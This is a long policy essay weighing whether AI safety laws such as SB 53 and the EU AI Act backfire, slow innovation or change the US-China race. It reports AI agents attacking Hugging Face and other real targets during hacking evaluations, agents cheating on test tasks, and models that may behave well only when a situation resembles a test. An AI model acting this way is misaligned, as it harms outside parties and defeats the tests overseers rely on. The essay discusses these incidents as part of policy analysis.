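The rule in the paper's example requires a safety level of 0.49, which causes only a tiny loss of safety. A requirement of 0.40 cuts the product's safety by a fifth. Below 0.375 the rule has no effect, because the creator earns more by continuing to contribute. A rule also cannot backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the firms would reach without it. Safety still falls to 0.49 if the firms can renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the 0.49 rule. The paper also proves that for any fixed split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule on the adapter will backfire.

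In the last row of the table, the regulator sets adequate standards for both firms. Safety doubles, and each firm earns more than it did with no rule. The firms could not have reached this result through promises alone. Once the creator had added 0.5, the adapter could earn about 0.31 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it kept its promise to add 0.5. The creator would foresee this and add less. A law that binds both firms solves the problem, much as it would for the two rival developers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

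### How far the backfire model applies

The theoretical model is mainly an argument against regulating only the uses of AI and not the underlying AI models, an approach popular with people who worry about burdening developers. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's duties on general-purpose models all bind the developers of the underlying models, so the theorem about weak rules on those who adapt the models doesn't apply to these laws.

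For catastrophic risks, the model's assumption that customers pay for safety matters more. Because they pay for it, the creator invests in safety voluntarily, and the rule backfires when the creator withdraws that investment. A hospital will pay for an AI system that makes fewer medical errors, but few customers will pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen. If a developer was spending almost nothing on a safeguard, a weak rule cannot reduce that spending much.

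Developers do spend money on such safeguards for other reasons, including their reputations, pressure from staff and fear of disaster. A weak law might reduce some of this voluntary effort by giving companies an official minimum to point to. That is a reasonable worry about a law like SB 53, but the model leaves out how companies respond to public and internal pressure.

The model also treats safety as a single number that the regulator can measure perfectly. The test results above suggest that safety has many parts, and that an AI system can improve on one while getting worse on another. The paper shows that regulation can backfire under a wide range of revenue shares and costs, but it includes no data on real companies.

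### False reassurance

A rule can also backfire if the people it protects feel safer and take less care. In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, Howell argues that early laws requiring a man with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor car gave the public a false sense of security, because people had no need to learn how to behave around faster cars. She fears that AI rules will do the same if regulators base them on familiar dangers instead of new ones. But she offers no evidence of how pedestrians behaved, and the cars were at least slow while the flags were required.

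In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined the equipment, such as seat belts and padded dashboards, that the United States began to require in new cars in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without this equipment. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and found that the rules had not reduced the total. He attributed this to people driving less carefully in safer cars. Some of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed.

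Later research mostly supports a weaker version of his claim. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used data on seat belt use in each American state and found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive carelessly. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) did find that NASCAR drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. But racing drivers have unusually much to gain from taking risks, so they are probably a poor guide to ordinary motorists.

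Kip Viscusi (1984) found what he called a "lulling effect" from safety caps on medicine bottles. American law had required child-resistant caps on most aspirin since 1972. By 1978, bottles with these caps accounted for 73 per cent of aspirin poisonings among young children, up from 40 per cent, although their share of sales had hardly changed. Viscusi found no significant fall in aspirin poisonings attributable to the caps, and an increase in poisonings from other painkillers. He suggested that parents had become less careful about where they kept medicines, and that some left the awkward caps off.

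But Rodgers (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Child-Resistant Packaging for Aspirin*, studied deaths over a longer period and concluded that the packaging cut the rate of child deaths from aspirin by about a third. The two findings are compatible, since caps might prevent the largest overdoses without preventing many small ones. Rodgers also studied only aspirin, so his result does not rule out the increase Viscusi reported in poisonings from other medicines.

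These studies suggest that safety rules sometimes lead people to take less care, but rarely so much less that the whole benefit is lost. For AI, the effect would depend on how closely people check a model's work. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of tasks and its user catches nine out of ten of those mistakes. Harm then occurs in 0.2 per cent of tasks. Now suppose a safety rule halves the rate of mistakes to 1 per cent. If the user keeps checking as before, harm falls to 0.1 per cent. If the user relaxes and catches only seven out of ten mistakes, harm rises to 0.3 per cent.

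AI users may be more prone than drivers to take extra risks when safety rules make them feel protected. A driver who takes a risk may die, whereas a company that stops checking its agents saves money immediately and may harm only outsiders, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study of car safety rules. Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing agents' failure rates instead of certifying them as safe. A customer who learns that an agent cheats in 8 per cent of runs has a reason to keep watching it, but would be more likely to stop if the same agent were certified as safe.

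### Tests that cause accidents

A duty to test models can directly create danger, because testing whether an AI agent can break into computer systems means letting it try. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test. In 2026 AISI, a government tester, disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since strengthened the security of its tests and says more work is needed.

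A law that required every developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, perhaps with several outside evaluators, would create more opportunities for an accident. This is a poor reason to stop testing, because customers would otherwise discover those abilities themselves, with fewer precautions. But the law should set security standards for the tests as well as the models, and apply them to government testers too.

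### The record of SB 53 and the EU AI Act

Laws on frontier models are too new to have much of a record. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission had been able to enforce the EU's duties on general-purpose models for only four months.

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have made safety practices more formal. Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to, and sixteen companies had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The main change is that California can now enforce the frameworks. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed a code of practice in 2025 that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. They committed to sending the European Commission a risk report on each of their most capable models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta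 refused to sign.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

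Whoever was right, the dispute exposes a weakness in the law. A company that writes the rule it must follow can benefit from making it vague or promising less. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It gave competition as a reason, and SB 53 may have had nothing to do with the decision. But a law that punishes broken promises gives every company a reason to make fewer of them, and critics of weak rules should worry most about this kind of backfire.

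Public enforcement has mostly relied on older laws, as in California's lawsuit over the July attack. The Commission may also take a long time to use its new powers. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and fined the company two years later. At that pace, the first large penalty for an AI model would come in 2028.

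Nobody can yet say how much either law has reduced risk. SB 53 covers both OpenAI and Google, yet their models came first and last in the table of Gray Swan's results. SB 53 sets no limit on cheating, so both companies could be complying fully. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need to estimate how the companies would have behaved without it, which is hard because companies generally sell the same model in places with and without safety rules. Independent tests repeated over several years would help, especially if researchers compared results from before and after a new duty began. Until recently there were few such tests, and InternetUA notes that most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own evaluations.

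### Testing to the letter

Once a law depends on a test, companies have a reason to improve their test results instead of making their products safer. Volkswagen did this by installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million vehicles had the software by the time American regulators exposed it in 2015.

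Volkswagen's engineers set out to deceive regulators, but an AI developer could get a similar result without meaning to. If a company trains a model until it does well on safety tests, the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble a test, and the company might not know.

Cheating on tests can also make models look more or less dangerous than they are, depending on what the test measures. Under ordinary instructions, the models that Kouremetis studied appeared to complete 41.5 per cent of the hacking tasks on average, but they solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. A regulator who relied on the higher figure would have overestimated their hacking ability and might have restricted a model unnecessarily. On a test of good behaviour, undetected cheating would make a model look safer than it was.

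Evaluators can catch much of this cheating with enough work. AISI has people check the records of its test runs before it publishes results on what models can do. According to 茄子, it found that asking a model whether it had cheated was unreliable, and that reading the model's written reasoning missed some cases. Earlier audits of one popular hacking benchmark found very little cheating, and one by the US government found it in only 0.3 per cent of records. The gap between these figures and Kouremetis's may partly reflect different models and tasks, but it suggests that a light audit can be badly misleading.

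Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in training data, and a regulator could do the same. It could also change the tests often and let inspectors investigate anything suspicious. These measures make it harder to train for the test, but they are less fair to companies than a detailed public test would be, because companies are less sure in advance what they must do to comply.

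### Whether weak rules lead to strong ones

Many people who want a ban on superintelligence also support modest laws in the meantime, such as testing or disclosure requirements. They do not expect these requirements to prevent extinction, but they hope the requirements will make stronger laws possible. This might happen in several ways.

The most convincing argument that imperfect rules reduce risk is that they would make it easier for a government to halt dangerous development. To do that, a government would need to know who was training large models and where their chips were, and it would need staff who understood the technology. Reporting duties and a public testing body would provide some of this. Incident reports and whistleblower protections could also bring a near miss to public attention, which might persuade voters and politicians to act before something worse happened. But there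 may be no visible warning, or it may come too late.

The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly forbade false labels and did not require companies to test medicines for safety. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration tracked down most of the remaining supply, but it could legally seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The 1906 law had failed to prevent the deaths, but it had created an agency that could limit the damage and explain what had gone wrong.

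The history of chemicals regulation is less encouraging. In its first forty years, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 rarely allowed the United States to ban a toxic chemical. It let about 60,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without new tests. In 1991 a court overturned most of the government's ban on asbestos because officials had not met the law's demanding conditions. Congress did not substantially strengthen the law until 2016.

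Another hope is that people who accept a small measure will more readily accept a large one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked householders in California to put up a large, ugly sign that told people to drive carefully. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had already agreed to display a small sign with a similar message.

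The effect is much less reliable than this suggests. Beaman and colleagues (1983) combined fifteen years of experiments and found only a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or one in the opposite direction. The experiments also tested individuals who received small personal requests, whose situation is very different from that of a legislature facing lobbyists and elections.

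Weak rules might instead reduce demand for stronger ones, if politicians can say they have already dealt with the problem. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found some evidence of this in climate policy. In six experiments, people were less willing to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a cheap measure that automatically enrolled households in green energy plans. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the cheap measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. If the same is true of AI, supporters of a modest law should be frank about how much risk it leaves. Exaggerating its benefits might help it pass but would make a stronger law less likely.

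Events since 2025 do not settle the question for AI. California's law, SB 53, came before New York's similar one, and members of Congress proposed much stronger bills a year later. But the attack on Hugging Face happened in between and may have increased support for regulation more than either law did. California had also considered a stricter bill first, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 before signing SB 53.

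Campaigning for a disclosure law also takes time that campaigners could spend pushing for a ban. The loss is serious for a group that drafts a weak bill and lobbies for it, especially if the group thinks superintelligence is only a few years away. It is small for a group that only endorses a bill others have written.

A weak law is most likely to block a stronger one when it contains a clause barring stronger laws, as the Thune–Klobuchar draft did for state AI laws. If Congress passed such a clause with low federal standards, California and New York could not tighten their own rules in response to a new danger and would have to wait for Congress to act again. Companies may accept federal duties mainly in return for such a clause. Legislators who see a modest law as a first step should therefore leave the states free to go further.

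## How much safety rules slow innovation

A law that reduces risk can still do more harm than good. Opponents of AI regulation worry most about lost innovation, which can happen in several ways. Staff who write reports for a regulator have less time to build products. A company that has to wait for a test or an approval releases its product later. Some people never launch a product because the rule would make it unprofitable. And when a law is unclear, companies may avoid things that it allows.

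Rules can speed up innovation too. Customers may adopt a product sooner if rules lead them to trust it, and a common standard lets companies' products work together. A rule that prevents a serious accident may save an industry from a public backlash.

Nobody has yet measured these effects for laws on frontier models. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's personal data law, which took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over the data companies hold about them and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

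### The GDPR and mobile apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's app store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number on offer was 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by almost a million within a year. The study concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of apps and cut launches of new ones by 47.2 per cent.

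The missing launches probably mattered more than the exits, because the apps that left had few users. Developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed. After the GDPR, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as sharply as total launches, so the law seems to have prevented successes as well as failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. This estimate does not include the value of the extra privacy.

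A response from the University of Oxford (2022) offers another explanation for the exits from Google's app store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, then removed those that developers had not updated. This was the store's first large clean-up in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day, well before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps on Apple's store, which had always removed outdated ones, hardly changed in spring 2018.

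This is a strong objection to the finding on exits but a weaker one to the finding on launches. Janßen and colleagues show that launches on Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. This comparison is imperfect, because Apple had begun rejecting apps built from templates in 2017. The study also lacked a good control group, because the GDPR applies to any app with users in the EU.

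Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These answers do not depend on either store's policies, but the survey left out developers who had already given up. The GDPR therefore probably did reduce the number of apps, though perhaps by much less than a third.

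### The GDPR and venture investment

Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021) compared investment deals for young technology companies in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019, so that a worldwide boom or slump would affect both sides. After the GDPR took effect, the EU had 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was larger, about 31 per cent, for ventures that relied more on data, as one would expect if the law was the cause.

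But a relative fall can overstate the loss. If each region had 100 deals a month and 15 European deals moved to the United States, the EU would have 85 deals and the United States 115. EU deals would have fallen by 26 per cent relative to American deals but by only 15 per cent in absolute terms, and the total would not have changed. The distortion in the study was probably smaller than in this example, because the American market is larger and the study found similar results when it compared the EU with the rest of the world.

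Jia, Jin and Wagman suggest that part of the problem was uncertainty about what national authorities would accept as compliance and how strictly they would enforce the law. In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), Jia, Jin and colleagues found that American investors did fewer deals in the EU but partly made up for this by joining deals led by European investors. Perhaps having a local partner who understood the law reassured them. The original study ends less than a year after the GDPR took effect, so it cannot show whether investment recovered once people got used to the rules.

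Both studies are poor guides to the effects of a law like SB 53. The GDPR covered almost anyone who handled Europeans' personal data, including developers working alone, and it made targeted advertising harder. In the German survey, 38 per cent of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. SB 53 places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and does not restrict how they make money. The GDPR evidence is more relevant to broad AI laws that cover small businesses.

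### What the EU's AI Act costs

The EU's AI Act is a broad safety law, but there are no reliable figures yet for what it costs companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The Commission still relies on a 2021 estimate, which put the cost at no more than about €10,000 for a company that offers a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. Some of these companies would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The estimated total across the EU was €200 million to €600 million a year.

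These figures assume that companies can follow official technical standards, but those standards were not ready. The Commission surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early and estimated that missing standards would raise costs by an average of 34 per cent, or €68 million to €204 million a year. That average appears to count the 40 per cent of companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Excluding those companies, the average would be about 57 per cent, or €113 million to €340 million a year. The survey had only 44 respondents, so neither average is reliable.

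The 2021 estimate omitted one of the most expensive duties, which legislators added during negotiations. It requires companies to ensure that their staff understand the AI they provide or use. The Commission later estimated that this would cost each company at most €1,000 a year, but because the duty applies to about 223,000 companies, the total could reach €223 million a year.

### Why the EU postponed part of the Act

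The EU has since delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The official reasons were mostly about readiness. The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Many member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. When the European Commission asked small and medium-sized companies about their difficulties with the Act, 30 per cent mentioned uncertainty about what it covered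 and which rules applied, 12 per cent a lack of resources, and 8 per cent bureaucracy or duplication.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline does not change. The survey answers suggest that uncertainty was the bigger problem, but companies responded before the high-risk rules applied, when they had little experience of the burden.

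Some consumer groups and standards bodies warned that postponing the rules would discourage companies from investing in compliance. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Commission expected its proposed changes to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, but did not carry out a separate impact assessment. The savings estimate does not include any harm the delayed rules would have prevented.

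The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule. These duties also lacked official standards, but developers could follow the code of practice instead. Workable guidance is easier to write for a handful of large developers than for every company that makes medical devices or recruitment software.

### Compliance costs and the price of a frontier model

Companies do not publish what they spend on complying with SB 53, but a rough estimate is possible. If a developer needs 20 full-time specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, it would spend $10 million a year, or 2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that has to meet all the law's duties. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold each year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. The yearly compliance bill would be 1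 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion run.

The extra cost is probably lower, because the leading developers already did much of this work voluntarily. Requiring outside audits or embedded evaluators would raise it, but a developer would need 200 specialists for the cost to reach $100 million, a tenth of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

Compliance costs are therefore a weak objection to laws limited to frontier developers, but they would be a much stronger one if legislators lowered the threshold to include start-ups and universities. A threshold can also discourage companies from growing past it, but few companies would keep their revenue below $500 million to save $10 million.

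### Delayed releases

Delay can cost a frontier developer far more than paperwork does. If a new model would earn $500 million a month, a one-month delay would cost 50 times the annual cost of the 20 specialists, unless customers simply buy later. Delay also postpones the benefits to users and may reduce the American lead over China. In June, David Sacks put that lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

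Europeans have already waited longer for some AI products.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection law |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection law |
| Apple's AI features for iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law for large platforms |

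None of these delays came from a rule on AI safety, but they show that companies will hold a product back from a market of 450 million people when they are unsure about the law. A vague safety rule could have the same effect. The delays are weaker evidence of how much innovation Europe lost, because the companies had already developed the products and released them there within 4 to 18 months. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation. Apple, for example, objected to competition rules that would have required it to open its devices to rivals.

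A more abrupt example came in 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its new Fable model. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, "to ensure compliance", according to GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*. Because Anthropic could not apply the rule only to the people it covered, the rule was much more disruptive than its text implied.

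How much a waiting period slows progress depends on whether the developer may work on its next model in the meantime. Suppose a developer completes a new model every six months, and a rule adds two months of testing before release. If work on the next model can continue during testing, each model comes out two months late, and the delay doesn't grow. If the developer must finish testing before it starts the next model, each generation takes eight months, so the sixth model comes out after four years instead of three.

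Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is closer to the second arrangement, because it would delay work on the next model. But researchers could keep working with older models, which may help explain why Lifland estimated a delay to automated AI research of only about two months. Supporters of pacing want this delay.

### How rules can help innovation

In the 1990s the EU required mobile networks to use a single standard, GSM, while several standards competed in the United States. Companies had been reluctant to invest heavily in equipment that might not work with everyone else's. Finland's Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson then became world leaders in network equipment. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) use this example to argue that the right rule can increase innovation. They also warn that a government that chooses a standard too early may lock in a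 poor one, which is a serious risk for AI safety tests while the science is so unsettled.

The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules could lead companies to innovate. Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence that such rules encourage some kinds of innovation, but the claim that they make companies more productive overall is more controversial. Hardly anyone has tested either claim on digital rules. European legislators hoped that the GDPR would create a thriving industry in privacy technology, but it did not. Amazon, Microsoft and several national regulators were among the organisations that supported Meyers and de Streel's paper, but its conclusions are more favourable to regulation than one might expect from that.

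The evidence that regulation builds trust is also thin. The European Commission cites a survey by the technology company Cisco in which 96 per cent of organisations said the benefits of their privacy spending outweighed the costs. But the respondents were security and privacy professionals, whose jobs depend on that spending.

Accidents can set a technology back. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. A rule that prevented the accident might have saved a company worth billions. But its competitor Waymo kept operating and expanded to more cities, so the backlash mainly hurt Cruise. After a much larger accident, governments might also restrict companies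 that were not responsible. The attack on Hugging Face led to a lawsuit against OpenAI alone, but the nonprofits that want to freeze frontier development are suing five companies.

### Whether regulation explains Europe's lag

Opponents of regulation often point out that Europe has stricter technology laws than the United States and far fewer leading technology companies. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that the first fact does not explain the second. She gives other causes:

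- **A fragmented market.** Member states often apply EU laws differently, which makes it expensive for a company to expand across the continent.
- **Scarce capital.** European start-ups depend heavily on bank loans, and banks avoid risky ventures that American investors would fund.
- **Harsh bankruptcy laws.** European laws favour creditors, so failure costs an entrepreneur more.
- **Migration and labour.** Bradford also blames differences in immigration policy and the flexibility of labour markets.

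Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets long before the GDPR took effect, so the law cannot be why they are American, and repealing it would not create European equivalents. Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, which has one of the strictest AI laws in the country, although they were established there before it passed.

The best reply is that Bradford explains why Europe was already behind, while the GDPR studies measure what changed after a new law. Europe had cautious banks and harsh bankruptcy laws before and after May 2018, so they cannot easily explain a sudden fall in deals relative to the United States. Some of her causes also overlap with regulation. If the GDPR made investors avoid European start-ups, it worsened the shortage of capital. Fragmented enforcement across member states is also part of a law's cost, and The Regulatory Review's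 *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* reports that Bradford herself says it raises companies' costs.

Both arguments can be correct. Regulation probably explains little of the gap between Europe and the United States, but a badly designed law can still widen it. Legislators cannot infer from Europe's lag that a narrow law on frontier models would ruin the American industry, or from Bradford's argument that such a law would not slow the industry at all.

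### Which rules are cheap and which are expensive

The table ranks the main kinds of rule roughly from those that slow innovation least to those that slow it most. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured most of these effects for AI.

| Rule | Main cost to innovation | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Staff time at a few rich companies | Vague duties or a low threshold |
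| Frontier developers test their models and admit auditors while development continues | Staff time and perhaps a short delay | Too few qualified evaluators, so that companies have to queue |
| Government approves each model before release | Delay and uncertainty | No deadline or unclear criteria |
| Every company that builds or uses AI meets detailed requirements | A small cost to each company but a large total, with fewer new entrants | Missing standards and inconsistent enforcement |
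| Companies wait between generations of models, or governments cap computing power | Slower progress across the field | Long waits that add up over several generations |
| Nobody may build a class of system | All the benefits that only those systems could bring | A definition that covers safer systems too |

An expensive rule may be worth its cost if the danger is large enough, and a cheap rule can still waste money, as when a reporting duty changes nobody's behaviour.

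Legislators can ease some of these burdens, but doing so often reduces safety. Meyers and de Streel recommend that companies that follow official guidance be protected from penalties. This would reduce uncertainty, but companies would also know exactly which tests to train their models for. Deadlines for officials involve a similar trade-off. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees in return for meeting deadlines, and by the end of the decade the typical review took about one year instead of two. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An AI regulator with a 60-day limit and too few staff might similarly approve an unsafe frontier model.

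## Whether one country's restraint makes the AI race more dangerous

A delay that costs a company a few months of sales could also cost a country its lead in AI. The race argument against American restraint has four links:

1. Safety rules slow the developers that obey them.
2. The slowdown costs the leading country much of its lead.
3. The rival that benefits is less careful.
4. The total danger therefore rises.

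The first link applies much more to waiting periods between models than to reporting duties. It also matters whether a rule covers building AI or selling it. The EU's duties cover any general-purpose model that a company offers in Europe, wherever the company trained it, so they give foreign developers no advantage there. A limit on training in American data centres would bind only the developers that use them.

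### An example with numbers

Suppose that two countries are racing to build a very powerful AI system and that only the first system matters. The leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and its system would cause a disaster with a probability of 20 per cent. The rival's system would cause one with a probability of 30 per cent. The total risk is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Now the leader adopts a safety rule that halves its own risk to 10 per cent but cuts its chance of winning to 60 per cent. The total becomes

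0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18.

The rule makes the world a little safer, even though it makes the more dangerous rival four times as likely to win as it would be otherwise. The rule would backfire only if it cut the leader's chance of winning below 45 per cent.

The result depends on the assumptions. In each row of the table, the leader starts with a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent risk.

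| Leader's risk under the rule | Rival's risk | Total risk without the rule | Total risk if the leader's chance falls to 60% | Rule backfires if the leader's chance falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 21% | 18% | 45% |
| 18% | 30% | 21% | 22.8% | 75% |
| 10% | 60% | 24% | 30% | 72% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 14% | Never |

The race argument is strongest when the rule takes a lot of time and adds little safety (second row) or when the rival is far more reckless than the leader (third row). It fails in the last row, where the two countries would be equally dangerous without the rule.

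The example also assumes that the loser never finishes its system. If both countries eventually finish their systems and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 44 per cent without the rule and 37 per cent with it, whoever finishes first. In that case restraint helps, unless the leader needs its head start to defend itself against the rival's system.

### Whether rules would cost the United States its lead

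There is no agreed measure of the American lead. In June, David Sacks estimated it at six to nine months. In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took first place on a coding leaderboard. This suggests the gap is small for at least one important skill, although a company can tune a model to do well on a particular leaderboard.

Chris Hyams, a former technology executive on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, thinks China is not close to catching up. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026), Hyams cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. They can also rent chips abroad, but the gap is still large.

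Even with a lead of six months, a country could adopt some rules and stay ahead. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period would use up about two of those months. But the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work is longer than the entire lead that Sacks estimates, so a slowdown of that length would let China take the lead unless China slowed down too.

If American companies slowed down, China might slow somewhat too, without meaning to. Hyams points out that much Chinese progress has come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If half of China's progress depended on copying American models, a four-month American delay would also delay China by two months, and the American lead would shrink by only two months. The figure of one half is a guess, and China would no longer be held back if it stopped copying. Distillation also gives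 American companies a reason to prevent copying, which would lengthen their lead without requiring them to develop models faster.

Export controls offer another way to protect the lead. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If the controls add three months to the lead, American developers can spend those months on testing and still have the lead they would have had without the controls. But Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which is more powerful than the chips that earlier rules allowed. Hyams objects that a government truly afraid of China would not supply it with chips. Supporters of the sales reply that controls push China to develop its own chips, whereas exports keep it dependent on American ones. They may be right, but a government that allows the sales cannot easily argue that a few weeks of safety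 testing would help China too much.

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thinks the United States could lose in two ways. China could reach superintelligence first, or it could supply the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. China already leads in open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months, and Leavy fears that developing countries will come to depend on such models. He argues that Amodei's plan would make matters worse because nobody can inspect or recall an open-weight model once it is public.

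Leavy is right that tests before release and recall powers suit closed models better than open ones. But most leading American developers already keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, so safety rules did not give China its lead in open models. Congress could also exempt less capable open models, which are enough for many of the uses that make Qwen popular. Leavy's other worry rests on the assumption that the first country to reach superintelligence wins, but building it first is not a win if the developer cannot control the system.

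Governments can also misjudge how hard a rival is racing. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project during the Second World War, but by 1942 the German army had given up hope of building one in time to use in the war. American investigators learned late in 1944 that Germany was far from having a bomb, and the United States continued its own project.

### Whether China would be less careful

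China already has binding rules on AI. Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. Rules from January 2023 require companies to label deepfakes and get consent from people whose faces or voices they alter. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that can influence opinion. An official standard calls for testing models with at least 2,000 questions and sets a minimum refusal rate of 95 per cent for questions a model ought to refuse.

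China regulates its AI developers through rules that have no federal equivalent in the United States. But these rules mainly target forbidden political content, fraud and harm to individuals. The rules on generative AI also exempt research and models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not have covered a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

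China's leaders have selfish reasons to worry about losing control of AI. Hyams reports that Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, argued in September that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule and called for tighter controls. A government that tolerates no rival at home is unlikely to welcome an AI system it cannot control, though it might still underestimate the danger.

China's safety record in other industries is encouraging too. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Ding as saying that China has achieved "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, which puzzled him enough to start a research project on it. These industries are an imperfect guide to AI, because engineers understand how aircraft and reactors fail, and a country gains little by building an airliner a few months before its rival. Still, the record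 is a good reason not to assume that a Chinese laboratory would be more careless than an American one, as is the fact that the best-documented loss of control over AI so far happened at an American company.

### Who would hold the power

Some people would oppose American restraint even if it made a disaster less likely, because they don't want an authoritarian government to control the most powerful AI. The earlier example can include this concern. Let a disaster count as a loss of 1, and let e be the loss if China wins safely. The expected loss without the rule is

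0.21 + (0.1 × 0.7) × e,

and with the rule it is

0.18 + (0.4 × 0.7) × e.

The rule is worthwhile only if a safe Chinese victory would be less than one seventh as bad as a disaster. Someone who thinks it would be a fifth as bad should therefore oppose the rule, even though the rule lowers the risk of disaster.

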